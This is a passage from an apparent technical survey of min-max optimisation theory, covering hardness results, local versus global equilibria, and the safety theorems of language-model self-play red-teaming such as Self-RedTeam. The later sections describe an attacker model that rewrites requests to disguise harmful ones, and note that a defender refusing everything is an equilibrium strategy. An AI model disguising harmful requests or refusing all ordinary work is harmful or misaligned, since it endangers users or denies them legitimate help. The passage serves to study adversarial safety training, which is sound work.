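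Apart from a term described below, the loss is the sum of s · H over nodes. The factor s is the value the node should have, computed from the distances at the inputs to its gate. H depends only on the node's own variables and is meant to push them apart when s = 1. When s = 0, there is no such push.

A node's distance also affects the gates that the node feeds into, so the players have a reason to change the distance for its effect elsewhere in the circuit. This adds an unwanted term 2Δ(x − y) to the loss's slope in the defender's variables and subtracts the same term from the slope in the attacker's. The strength Δ depends on the rest of the circuit, and if Δ is large, the term can outweigh H.

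To deal with this, the construction gives each node n copies of its variables and adds M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to the loss for copy i. The numbers M_i are evenly spaced from far below zero to far above it. The unwanted term in copy i then has strength M_i + Δ, so it almost disappears in copies where M_i is close to −Δ.

Adding copies could also make Δ larger, but the wrong guesses keep it from growing as fast as the range of guesses. Where M_i + Δ is far from zero, the players are in a chase like the one in the game (x − y)². The defender chases the attacker if M_i + Δ is positive, and the attacker chases the defender if it is negative. The chaser can gain by moving closer until it has almost caught up, so at a stationary point the gap between them is at most roughly proportional to 1/|M_i + Δ|. Because the guesses are evenly spaced, the sum of these gaps is at most roughly proportional to log n.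 Δ therefore grows no faster than log n, while the range of guesses grows in proportion to n, so with enough copies some guesses must be nearly right.

H should always push the variables apart when s = 1, but Brouwer's theorem implies that any H of the required form has a resting point with x = y. The proof therefore uses an H for which finding such a point means solving a second PPAD-hard problem, called LinVI. Every stationary point of the whole game then gives a solution either to the circuit or to LinVI. Both were built from the same End-of-the-Line problem, so a solution to either one gives a solution to that problem.

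The stationary points in this construction need not be local minimax points. At a node with s = 0, in some copies the defender chases the attacker, and the attacker rests where any small move away would raise the loss. The proof therefore does not establish how hard it is to find a local minimax point in games that have one.

### Counting queries

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on PPAD being hard. They counted queries, where one query reveals the loss and its gradient at one pair (x, y). For some smooth losses, any algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries to find an ε-approximate stationary point, where c > 0 is a constant and ε again shrinks polynomially with d. The bound holds even if the algorithm does unlimited computation between queries.

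The February construction could not give this bound, because an algorithm given the whole circuit could in principle find a solution without any queries. The new construction adds gates whose outputs an algorithm can learn only by querying. It also replaces LinVI, which can be solved with polynomially many queries, with the problem of finding a Brouwer fixed point. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding one can take exponentially many queries.

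The bound still holds if each query also returns second derivatives, or derivatives up to any fixed order. It therefore applies to STay-ON-the-Ridge, which is guaranteed to reach a stationary point eventually, but not in polynomially many steps. The bound doesn't apply to the faster method of Dong and colleagues, but only because that method assumes a regularity condition that many smooth losses don't meet.

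| Problem | Queries to the loss and its gradient |
|---|---|
| Convex-concave game | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε), even for a global solution |
| Minimisation of one nonconvex loss | Order 1/ε² |
| Nonconvex for the defender, concave for the attacker | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave game | Exponential in a power of d in the worst case, when ε shrinks polynomially with d |

Jin and colleagues' scheme of training against near-perfect attacks is consistent with the last row. It needs only polynomially many defender steps, but each step requires an attack close to the worst possible, and finding one can be just as intractable when the loss isn't concave in the attack.

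### Quadratic losses

The losses in these proofs encode entire circuits, but much simpler losses are also hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the loss is a sum of terms such as 3x₁y₂ or −x₁x₂, with no squares and with each variable in at most three terms. Linear losses are easy, so a hard loss can't be much simpler than this.

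For a quadratic loss the slopes are linear, so if one knew which variables were at their limits, one could find the others by solving a set of linear equations. This is hard to know because each variable can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3^d combinations for d variables. This difficulty matters more for bounded pixel changes than for unbounded network weights.

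Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved the quadratic result and applied it to games between teams, whose members share a payoff but choose their probabilities independently. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side, but linear programming is enough with one. The earlier method of mixing known defences can use linear programming because a single player controls all the defender's probabilities. It would not carry over to several defenders who randomise independently.

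### One variable per player

The proofs so far need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) considers the smallest case, with one variable per player. It builds a loss on a square by laying out paths that go only right and up. Approximate stationary points occur only at the ends of these paths, other than the starting point given in advance, so an algorithm may have to follow a path to its end to find one.

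For this case, they prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε queries to find a point that one GDA step moves by less than ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller raises this lower bound about tenfold. That is far from prohibitive, but it rules out methods like bisection, where each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of queries.

They also prove that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm is given a program that computes the loss. CLS is a class within PPAD for problems that have both a line to follow and a measure of progress. It includes finding a stationary point of a single loss to exponentially high accuracy. CLS-hardness is therefore weaker than PPAD-hardness, and the exact difficulty of the two-variable game is still unknown.

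### Consequences for real training

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that some losses are hard, but nobody has shown that the losses of real networks are among them. The proof therefore doesn't fully support their presentation of the theorem as a more fundamental reason why GANs and adversarially trained networks are difficult to train in practice. A run that fails to settle may instead have a poor step size or an attacker that is too slow.

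With the constants in the May proof, even the smallest hard game gives each player more than 10^64 variables. The exponent c in the query bound is only about 1/36, so the bound also grows slowly at first. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long it takes to train a network with billions of weights. These numbers aren't evidence that games of practical size are easy, because the proof was not designed to make them small.

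The exponential bound applies when the tolerance ε shrinks as the number of variables grows, but a developer may be satisfied with a fixed tolerance. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether polynomially many queries are enough for each fixed ε.

Checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. On a box, the most a player can gain to first order by moving one variable is the size of the slope in that variable times the distance to its limit in the direction that helps the player. A single gradient computation is enough to add up these gains for each player and compare the totals with ε. A developer can therefore check whether a particular run has reached an approximate stationary point, even though no theorem could have guaranteed that it would.

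The results do rule out a guarantee that some training method quickly finds an approximate stationary point for every smooth loss, at tolerances that shrink polynomially with d. Any theorem promising fast convergence at such tolerances has to assume more about the loss than smoothness, as Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do for wide two-layer networks. Such a theorem applies to a given network only if the network's loss satisfies the extra assumption.

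## What a local point promises when the attacker moves far away

Suppose a training run has reached a local minimax point (x*, y*) and the developer freezes the defender x*. By definition, there is some radius δ > 0 such that no attack within δ of y* causes a loss above f(x*, y*). The definition places no other limit on the loss from attacks on the frozen defender. A local Nash equilibrium gives the same guarantee, because the two definitions differ only in what they require of the defender.

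Neither definition gives a size for δ, so the radius could be 10 or one billionth. The calm version of Ma and colleagues limits the attacker's reply to a fixed multiple of the defender's move, but both may shrink to zero together, so it doesn't imply a particular distance either.

### Putting a size on the radius

Further assumptions about the loss can supply a size. Suppose the attacker's slope is zero at y*, the loss curves downwards there at a rate of at least m in every direction, and the second derivatives change at a rate of at most ρ. At a distance r from y*, the loss is then at most

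f(x*, y*) − m r²/2 + ρ r³/6

so no attack within r = 3m/ρ does better than y*. A sharp peak whose curvature changes slowly has a wide safe region around it. The developer can measure m at the point itself, but ρ describes the whole surrounding region.

Outside the safe region, the loss can grow only as fast as its slope allows. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance in y. Draw a straight line from y* to a more distant attack y, and assume that every point on it is an allowed attack. The line leaves the safe region at distance δ, where the loss is still at most f(x*, y*). The remaining distance r − δ can add at most L per unit, so

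f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) + L · (r − δ)

If f is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, this bound becomes useless a short distance beyond the safe region. With a score of 0.1 at the local point and L = 5, the bound reaches 1 at a distance of 0.18 beyond that region.

A developer might instead fix a radius δ in advance and ask for a point where no move within δ gains more than a tolerance ε. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* shows which combinations of δ and ε are feasible. If G is the steepest possible slope, any point qualifies when ε is at least Gδ, because no move within δ can gain more than that. When ε is of the order of δ², a point qualifies if its slope is nearly zero. When ε is smaller than δ² by a further power of δ, finding such a point is NP-hard. This holds even with a single player, so it also applies to a developer who has frozen the defender and only wants an attack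 that no other attack within δ beats by more than ε.

The same paper shows that gradient methods can efficiently reach a weaker target in games, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that the players obtain by sampling from their training history. On average, neither player can gain more than about δ² by shifting all its choices by the same small step. This guarantee is for an average over many earlier defenders, so it may not hold for the last one, which the developer would normally deploy.

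### A game with a single stationary point

The following loss has a sound local solution and a much more damaging attack some distance away:

f(x, y) = x² + 1 − y⁴/2 + 8y³/3 − 3y² − xy²

The defender's slope is 2x − y² and the attacker's is −2y(y² − 4y + 3 + x). The first is zero only if x = y²/2. With that x, the second is zero only if y = 0 or 1.5y² − 4y + 3 = 0, and the quadratic has no real solution. The only stationary point is therefore (0, 0).

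At that point the loss is 1, with f_xx = 2, f_yy = −6 and f_xy = 0. The point is a strict local Nash equilibrium and also a strict local minimax point. Because f_xx is positive, the point is stable under GDA at every speed ratio γ if the steps are small enough. By every local test, training can have no better outcome.

The table shows what other attacks do to the same defender, x = 0.

| Attack y | Loss |
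|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 1.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 5.5 |
| 3.72 | 1 |

Attacks between about 1.61 and 3.72 give a higher loss than y = 0, and the highest loss is 5.5, at y = 3. An attacker who starts near 0 and follows the slope never finds these attacks, because the loss first falls to 0.17 at y = 1. No negative y gives a higher loss than y = 0.

The safe radius is therefore 1.61. The curvature estimate gives a smaller but valid radius of 3m/ρ = 1.125, since m = 6 and the third derivative, 16 − 12y, is at most 16 for positive y. The steepest slope between 0 and 3 is about 4.23, so the bound for y = 3 is 1 + 4.23 × (3 − 1.61), or about 6.9. This is above the true value of 5.5, as an upper bound should be, but a developer would not know the radius or the slope for a real network.

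To find the best defender, rewrite the loss as

f(x, y) = x² + 1 + y² · [5/9 − x − (y − 8/3)²/2]

If x is at least 5/9, the bracket is never positive, so the worst attack is y = 0 and the worst-case loss phi(x) is x² + 1. If x is below 5/9, a distant attack does better than y = 0, and phi falls as x increases. The best defender is therefore x = 5/9, with a worst-case loss of 106/81, or about 1.31. The local Nash defender has a worst-case loss of 5.5, more than four times as high.

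At x = 5/9, the attacks y = 0 and y = 8/3 are equally damaging. The slope of the loss in x is 10/9 at y = 0 and −6 at y = 8/3. GDA can't stay at either point, because it decreases x when y = 0 and increases x when y = 8/3.

### Learning a defence and losing it

Training can pass through the best defender without stopping. In one example, training starts at (0, 3), where the attacker has already found the damaging attack, and the attacker moves much faster than the defender. As the defender moves, the attacker stays on the distant peak at y = 2 + √(1 − x).

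| Stage | Defender x | Attack y | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Passing the best defender | 0.56 | 2.67 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Distant peak about to vanish | 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 2 |
| Attacker has returned to 0 | about 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Passing the best defender again | 0.56 | 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |

The defender first increases x to block the distant attack. It goes past 5/9 because the attacker only compares nearby attacks, so it stays at the distant peak even though y = 0 is now better. At x = 1 the distant peak flattens and disappears, and the attacker climbs back to y = 0. A positive x now adds a penalty of x² for the defender and brings no benefit against the current attack, so the defender reduces x to zero and loses its defence against the distant attack it faced at the start of training.

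Over the last stretch, the training loss falls from 1.31 to 1 while the worst-case loss rises from 1.31 to 5.5. Someone watching only the training loss would conclude that the defender was still improving.

An attacker that always finds the worst attack in the whole range would prevent this. As soon as x fell below 5/9, it would switch to the distant attack and push the defender back. The two slopes, 10/9 and −6, balance if the distant attack makes up 5/32 of the training attacks, or about one in six. Against that mixture, x = 5/9 is the defender's best choice, and neither attack does better than the other. This is therefore a mixed equilibrium in which only the attacker randomises. In this game, the defender keeps its protection if training keeps including the old attack often enough, even when that attack is no longer the most damaging.

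### Pixels, weights and prompts

A radius is meaningful only in a specified space. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish games in which the players choose network weights from games in which they choose the inputs to fixed networks. In attacker-defender training, the attack variable can be either weights or inputs, so "nearby" can refer to distance between weights or distance between inputs.

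When y is a change to an image, two attacks are close if they alter the pixels in nearly the same way. But the allowed range can be much wider than δ. In the CIFAR10 setting, each of an image's 3,072 numbers can move by up to 8 in either direction, so two allowed attacks can differ by as much as 16 in every number. A rotation of the image usually falls outside this range, and then the game doesn't cover it at any radius.

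When y is a set of weights, two attackers that behave identically can have very different neighbourhoods, because a radius limits the change in weights and different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, so its effect depends on the product ab. At a = b = 1, a move of length 0.1 can raise the product by at most about 15%. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the unit computes the same function, but a move of the same length can double the product.

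An attacker's weights can also hide an obvious improvement. Suppose an attacker has only two prompts, A with a loss of 0.1 and B with a loss of 0.9. It writes B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is its only weight. At w = −10, p is about 0.000045, and the slope of the expected loss in w is about 0.000036. This would pass almost any practical test for a stationary point. Increasing w by 1 raises the loss by only about 0.00006, yet switching to B would raise it ninefold. If the attacker could adjust p directly, the slope would be 0.8, which is easy to detect.

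*Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this distortion. In the one-weight case, it divides the attacker's slope by the square of dp/dw, so that p changes at the rate it would if the attacker controlled it directly. With many variables, the correction uses the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This matrix must have full rank, meaning the weights can shift the outputs in every direction. A network can't shift the probabilities of all possible prompts in every direction, because it has far fewer weights than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens.

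Reinforcement learning adds a sampling problem, because the attacker's estimated slope depends on the prompts it happens to write. If it writes a certain kind of jailbreak once in a million attempts and trains on 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the jailbreak never occurs and so doesn't affect the estimate.

A small change in the attacker's weights can cause a large change in the prompt it writes. A slight shift in probabilities can change the first word, and every later word depends on that one. Conversely, attackers with very different weights may write prompts that differ by only one word.

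If the attack variable is the prompt, the definitions of local optimality guarantee very little. The smallest change to a prompt is one token, so any radius below one token contains only the original prompt, and every prompt is a local maximum. The attacker also can't respond to a small change in the defender's weights with an arbitrarily small change to the prompt. A pair of weights and prompt is therefore a local minimax point whenever small changes to the weights don't help against that prompt, and this guarantees nothing about other prompts.

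A developer can choose a fixed radius instead, such as all prompts within one or two token replacements. A 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours at one replacement and about 475 billion at exactly two, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Token distance is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while translating the request replaces nearly every token but keeps its meaning.

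### When every peak is the highest

Concavity in y is the simplest property of the loss that removes the need for a radius, because it makes every local maximum of the attack global. Suppose y* is a local maximum and some distant attack y causes a higher loss. The straight line between two points on a concave curve never rises above the curve, so the loss would exceed f(x*, y*) at points arbitrarily close to y*, which contradicts y* being a local maximum. So y* is a global maximum, and f(x*, y*) equals phi(x*).

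For the local guarantee to cover distant attacks, the loss only has to be concave in the attacker's variables. If the loss isn't also convex in the defender's parameters x, the defender may still be far from the best one, but the developer knows that defender's true worst-case loss.

Under a weaker assumption, the attacker can have many local maxima, as long as they are all equally high for any given defender. The sine game has this property because every peak has height 1. Jin and colleagues cite several machine-learning problems where other researchers have proved that all local optima are global.

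If the peaks are also sharply curved, a local minimax defender x* is a local minimum of phi, though not necessarily the global one. A small change in x moves the peak at y* slightly without removing it, and the moved peak is still as high as any other. Attacks near y* therefore produce the full worst-case loss for every defender close to x*, so the local worst-case loss equals phi around x*. The assumption that the peaks are equally high fails in the polynomial game, where the two peaks at x = 0 have heights 1 and 5.5.

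### Polyak-Łojasiewicz conditions

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition allows a loss to be neither convex nor concave, but rules out points where the slope is small and a large improvement is still possible. For the attacker, it requires a constant μ₂ > 0 such that, for every x and y,

‖∂f/∂y‖² ≥ 2μ₂ · [phi(x) − f(x, y)]

Rearranging this gives a bound on how far the current attack falls short of the worst one:

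phi(x) − f(x, y) ≤ ‖∂f/∂y‖² / (2μ₂)

The left-hand side compares the current attack with every allowed attack, however distant, but the right-hand side uses only the slope at the current attack. For example, if μ₂ = 0.1 and the slope has size 0.1, no attack can raise the loss by more than 0.05. No μ₂ satisfies the inequality for the polynomial game, because the slope at (0, 0) is zero but another attack can still raise the loss by 4.5.

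Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, impose a matching condition on the defender, with a constant μ₁. Under this two-sided condition, the stationary points, global Nash equilibria and global minimax points are all the same. Their example is

f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y

which is neither convex in x nor concave in y, but satisfies the condition with μ₁ = 1/16 and μ₂ = 1/11.

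They also prove that if a global Nash equilibrium exists, GDA converges to one from any start when the players take turns and use suitable step sizes. The guaranteed rate can be slow. For example, if ℓ, which bounds how fast the gradients change, is ten times both μ₁ and μ₂, the attacker's step size is 1,800 times the defender's, and the error may take about 25,000 updates to halve.

The guarantee is weaker when only one player satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee, 2018) shows that GDA with several attack steps per defender step then finds a point with slopes of size at most ε in about 1/ε² iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the attacker satisfies the condition, the loss at that point is close to the true worst-case loss for that defender, but a much better defender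 may exist.

Many current systems give the two players separate rewards. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extend the condition to such games by applying it to each player's own objective. Stationary points and Nash equilibria again coincide, but different equilibria can now have different values. In one of their examples, both players minimise

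(x₁ − 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ − 1)²

This equals 0 at the equilibria (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 2 at the equilibrium (0, 0). Convergence can also be much slower for some games that satisfy the condition than for others.

When the attacker and defender have separate rewards, even a global Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the attacker can't increase its *own* reward by changing the attack. It doesn't bound the defender's loss, because an attacker with other aims might accept less of that reward, for instance by writing less coherent prompts, and do the defender more harm.

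### Hidden convex-concave games

PL conditions are hard to check for a network, but they can follow from the way the loss is built. In a hidden convex-concave game, the loss has the form

f(x, y) = H(F(x), G(y))

where F and G turn the players' weights into outputs, and H is convex in the first output and concave in the second. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, call a pair of weights a von Neumann solution if its outputs form an equilibrium of H. At such a pair, neither player could gain even if it were free to choose any output directly. Since every set of attacker weights produces some output, the guarantee covers all of them, however different they are from y*.

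Other stationary points can remain where F or G gets stuck. Suppose the attacker has one weight y and the output b = y³ − 3y, and it maximises the loss −(b − 3)², which is highest at b = 3. The slope of b is zero at y = −1, where b = 2, and at y = 1, where b = −2. An attacker that starts below y = 1 ends at y = −1, with a loss of −1. An attacker that starts above y = 1 reaches y ≈ 2.10, where b = 3 and the loss is 0.

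Flokas and colleagues call a starting point safe if each weight, following the slope of its own output, can reach the value it needs for the solution. They prove that GDA with infinitely small steps converges from safe starting points if H is strictly convex in one output or strictly concave in the other. Without that strictness, GDA can circle forever, but adding a small penalty to H makes GDA converge to a solution of a slightly different game. Their proofs require each output to have its own group of weights, so they don't cover ordinary networks, where most weights affect many outputs.

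Sakos and colleagues drop this separation and prove convergence for a practical algorithm that takes finite steps and uses the corrected gradients described earlier. Instead of safe starting points, they assume that the full-rank condition holds for every setting of the weights. This assumption excludes points like y = −1 above. In one experiment, two small networks playing rock-paper-scissors reached the equilibrium, in which each move has probability 1/3.

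Once a run has stopped, the condition matters mainly at the final pair. By the chain rule, the gradient in the attacker's weights is the transposed derivative matrix of G times the gradient of H in the attacker's output. If the matrix has full rank and the gradient in the weights is zero, the gradient in the output must also be zero. Since H is concave in that output, the attack is then a global maximum. The matrix's smallest singular value, σ, measures how close it is to losing full rank. If H is strongly concave with constant μ, the current attack falls short of the worst one by at most ‖∂f/∂y‖² / (2μσ²). This bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero, even if the gradient in the weights is small.

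### The theorem for wide two-layer networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give conditions under which σ stays away from zero throughout training. Each player is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and random starting weights. The loss has a term that is strongly convex in the defender's outputs, a term that is strongly concave in the attacker's, and a term that multiplies the two sets of outputs. The players take turns updating.

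Their theorem says that this training converges exponentially fast to a global Nash equilibrium, with high probability, if each hidden layer has a width of at least about

μ² n³ / d

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input variables and μ is the strength of convexity in that player's outputs. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof first shows that wide networks with random weights very likely start with σ well above zero. Because the networks are smooth, σ stays above a fixed level as long as the weights remain within a distance R of the start. The two-sided PL condition holds inside this region, so the gap between the initial loss and its equilibrium value limits the total length of the training path. With enough width and suitably scaled starting weights, that length is less than R, so the players never leave the region. Patel and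 Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe that the players therefore already start mildly close to an equilibrium.

The width requirement is far beyond current practice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, each with 3,072 numbers, n³/d is about 41 billion hidden units. If μ and the missing constants are close to 1, the first layer alone would have about 125 trillion weights. This width is sufficient but may not be necessary. For ordinary training, known results need a width that grows only in proportion to n.

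Unlike the networks in this setting, deep networks have many layers of limited width, often with ReLU units and connections that skip layers. The derivative matrix can lose rank during training, and the proof doesn't show how to prevent this in a deep network. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis name depth as the main gap, and regard the differences in training algorithm and starting weights as less serious. They also assume that an equilibrium exists.

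The theorem's setup also differs from attacker-defender training in how the two networks interact. In the theorem, each network computes its outputs from its own fixed data, and only the loss combines the two sets of outputs. In attacker-defender training, the adversarial image or prompt is an input to the defender, so the hidden convex-concave form doesn't follow just from making both networks wide.

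A second theorem in the same paper lets the players choose inputs, but to two separate networks with fixed random weights. Training finds an approximate equilibrium with high probability if the starting inputs and the scale of the weights are suitable. A trained defender's weights are not random, so this result doesn't show that an attack on such a defender is close to the worst possible attack.

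### Attackers who keep climbing

The conditions so far restrict the loss. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) instead restricts the attacker's search method and allows almost any smooth, bounded loss. It does this partly because a local solution with a stated radius may not exist. In the sine game, for instance, once δ is somewhat larger than √ε, at least one player can gain more than ε from a move of length δ at every pair.

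The attacker can travel any distance, but only along a greedy path. At each point on the path, the loss must either rise faster than a threshold ε or curve upwards by more than √(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the second derivatives change. The loss may never fall faster than ε. The path can therefore leave a flat or slightly sloping spot if the loss curves upwards enough there, but it can't cross a deep valley. Let m(x, y) be the highest loss that the attacker can reach from y along any greedy path when the defender plays x.

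A pair (x*, y*) is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if y* is approximately a local maximum of the attack and x* is approximately a local minimum of m(x, y*). Because a tiny change in x may open a path to a distant peak, m can jump. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore cap m at its current value and average it over small random changes in x before testing its slope and curvature.

They prove that such a point exists for every bounded loss whose second derivatives don't change too fast, when both players' choices are unlimited. Their algorithm finds one from any start, with high probability, in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. It works in rounds:

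1. The defender tries small random changes to x. For each one, it simulates the attacker's climb from the current y and records the loss at the end.
2. If it finds a change that lowers this final loss by at least a fixed amount, it adopts the change.
3. The attacker then makes the climb that the defender simulated.

The third step doesn't raise the recorded loss, because the defender had already allowed for it. The loss after the attacker's climb therefore falls by a fixed amount in every round, and the rounds must end because that loss is bounded. GDA has no such measure of progress. The result doesn't contradict the hardness proofs for approximate stationary points, because those proofs concern a different target and limit each variable to a range.

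The definition covers some games that have no local minimax point, such as the earlier game y² − 2xy on the square from −1 to 1. Mangoubi and Vishnoi extend this game to the whole plane by reflecting it at the edges, and their theorem applies after slight smoothing. The defender no longer gains by pushing the attack off its peak, because it expects the attacker to climb to the next peak.

However, this adds little when the defender is frozen at x*. The long paths matter for comparing x* with other defenders, but at x* itself, y* is already approximately a local maximum, so no greedy path leads away from it. The guarantee about attacks on x* is therefore still local and doesn't cover a better attack that can be reached only by first lowering the attacker's objective.

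In one of Mangoubi and Vishnoi's examples, the loss has two series of hills, one lower than the other. The defender x = 0 forms an equilibrium with an attack at y = −2, on a low hill where the loss is about 0.2, and also with an attack at y = 2, on a high hill where the loss is about 1. A developer whose run ended on the low hill would underestimate the worst-case loss by a factor of about five. Mangoubi and Vishnoi also prove that every local Nash equilibrium of a smooth, bounded loss is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if the random changes are small enough.

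The point (0, 0) in the polynomial game therefore qualifies once we flatten the loss far from the origin to make it bounded. An attacker at y = 0 would have to let the loss fall from 1 to 0.17 before raising it to 5.5.

Looking ahead does change the run that starts at (0, 3). The defender again increases x to lower the distant peak. Just past x = 1, it foresees that the attacker would climb from y = 2 back to y = 0 and raise the loss from −0.67 to about 2, so it stops there. Its worst-case loss is then about 2, compared with 5.5 for GDA and a best possible value of 1.31. But the loss at the stopping point is −0.67, far below that worst case. The attack y = 2 counts as an approximate local maximum only because the loss is almost flat there, and an attacker that moved a little way towards 0 could climb the rest of the way.

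Mangoubi and Vishnoi state a similar limit on their definition. The definition covers attackers that use randomness, as long as they stop at local maxima, but not methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accept a lower loss to reach a higher one later. Real attackers can use such methods, and they can also get past a dip in the loss by restarting from many random points.

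## What the safety theorems for language-model self-play assume

A local solution does not rule out distant attacks, but some papers on training language models contain theorems about every possible prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium their defender answers every prompt safely, and Wen and colleagues prove a stronger version. Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. These results concern global equilibria between players who can assign any probability to any text. Training instead changes network weights in small steps, using only sampled prompts.

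### The Self-RedTeam game

In Self-RedTeam, the system by Liu and colleagues, one language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker receives a plain request, called a seed prompt, and rewrites it to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Both roles can reason privately before they write.

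A separate classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount otherwise. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also earn a reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless.

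At each training step, the current model writes a batch of attacks and replies, and the scores for both roles update the same weights. The attacker rewrites half of the seed prompts, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. At 128 prompts per step, a 200-step run uses about 25,600 prompts, of which the attacker rewrites about 12,800.

### Why an unsafe reply contradicts equilibrium

For their theorem, Liu and colleagues simplify the score to a reward r between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. The defender maximises the expected reward and the attacker minimises it. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt earns at least 0 and is therefore safe.

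The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt a₀.

1. The attacker could send a₀ every time, which would bring the expected reward down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the expected reward must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse every prompt, which would raise the expected reward to 0. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching either, so the expected reward must be at least 0.

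Both statements can't be true, so there is no such prompt.

Both steps rely on a global change in strategy. In step 1, the attacker switches to sending only a₀, which it may previously have sent once in a billion attempts or never. In step 2, the defender abandons all its replies at once. A local Nash equilibrium in the weights only rules out gains from small changes, so neither step works there.

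A developer doesn't need an exact equilibrium for the argument to work. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, the defender's expected reward is at least −ε, because refusing everything would earn 0. The attacker could also switch to any single prompt, so the defender's average reward on each prompt is at least −2ε. But ε must bound the gain from every possible switch, including large changes in strategy.

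The theorem also holds when the players can't choose every possible policy, as long as the attacker's network can produce any given prompt every time and the defender's network can refuse everything. Real networks can probably come close to both, but it is hard to know whether training has reached a pair where neither player would gain by switching to such a policy.

### Safe on average

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If the defender samples its replies, the argument bounds only their average reward, as Wen and colleagues point out.

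For example, suppose there are two prompts, A and B. No reply to A earns more than 0, and the defender refuses A. On B, the defender gives an unsafe reply half of the time and a safe one with a reward of 1 the other half. The attacker always sends A. It has no reason to switch, because the expected reward is 0 on either prompt. The defender has no reason to improve its replies to B, because the attacker never sends B. This is a global Nash equilibrium, but a user who sends B five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

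Equilibrium also doesn't imply that the defender is useful. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) considers a game in which the defender scores −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for any other. A defender that refuses everything gets the highest possible score, 0, whatever the attacker does, so refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. La Malfa and colleagues propose measuring helpfulness separately and choosing, among the defenders that always score 0, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds and its reward for answering them serve a similar purpose in training.

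### From the theorem to the training objective

Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about an equilibrium, "not a guarantee of convergence to one", and note that it covers only the zero-sum part of the reward. To connect it to the full objective, they interpret the extra rewards as soft penalties for breaking constraints. For instance, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. In this interpretation, large enough penalties approximate the constrained game.

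The paper states that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game, but the proof needs a repair. Its second step replaces the defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, but it would then have to assume that the network can represent such a defender, which is close to what the developer hopes to obtain from training. The first step also needs an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, which the constraint on the attacker may rule out.

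The proof also lets each player change strategy while the other's stays fixed, but in Self-RedTeam the roles share weights, so any change to the weights can affect both. Training can even stop at a point where each player would gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the expected reward is s + t, where the attacker controls s and the defender controls t, and a single shared weight w sets both equal to w. The attacker's update pushes w down at a rate of 1 and the defender's pushes it up at the same rate, so the updates cancel at every w, even though the attacker would gain by lowering s alone and the defender by raising t alone. A real model can separate the roles to some extent because each has different instructions. Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both cite interference between the roles as a reason to train two models.

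### MAGIC and the best reply to every prompt

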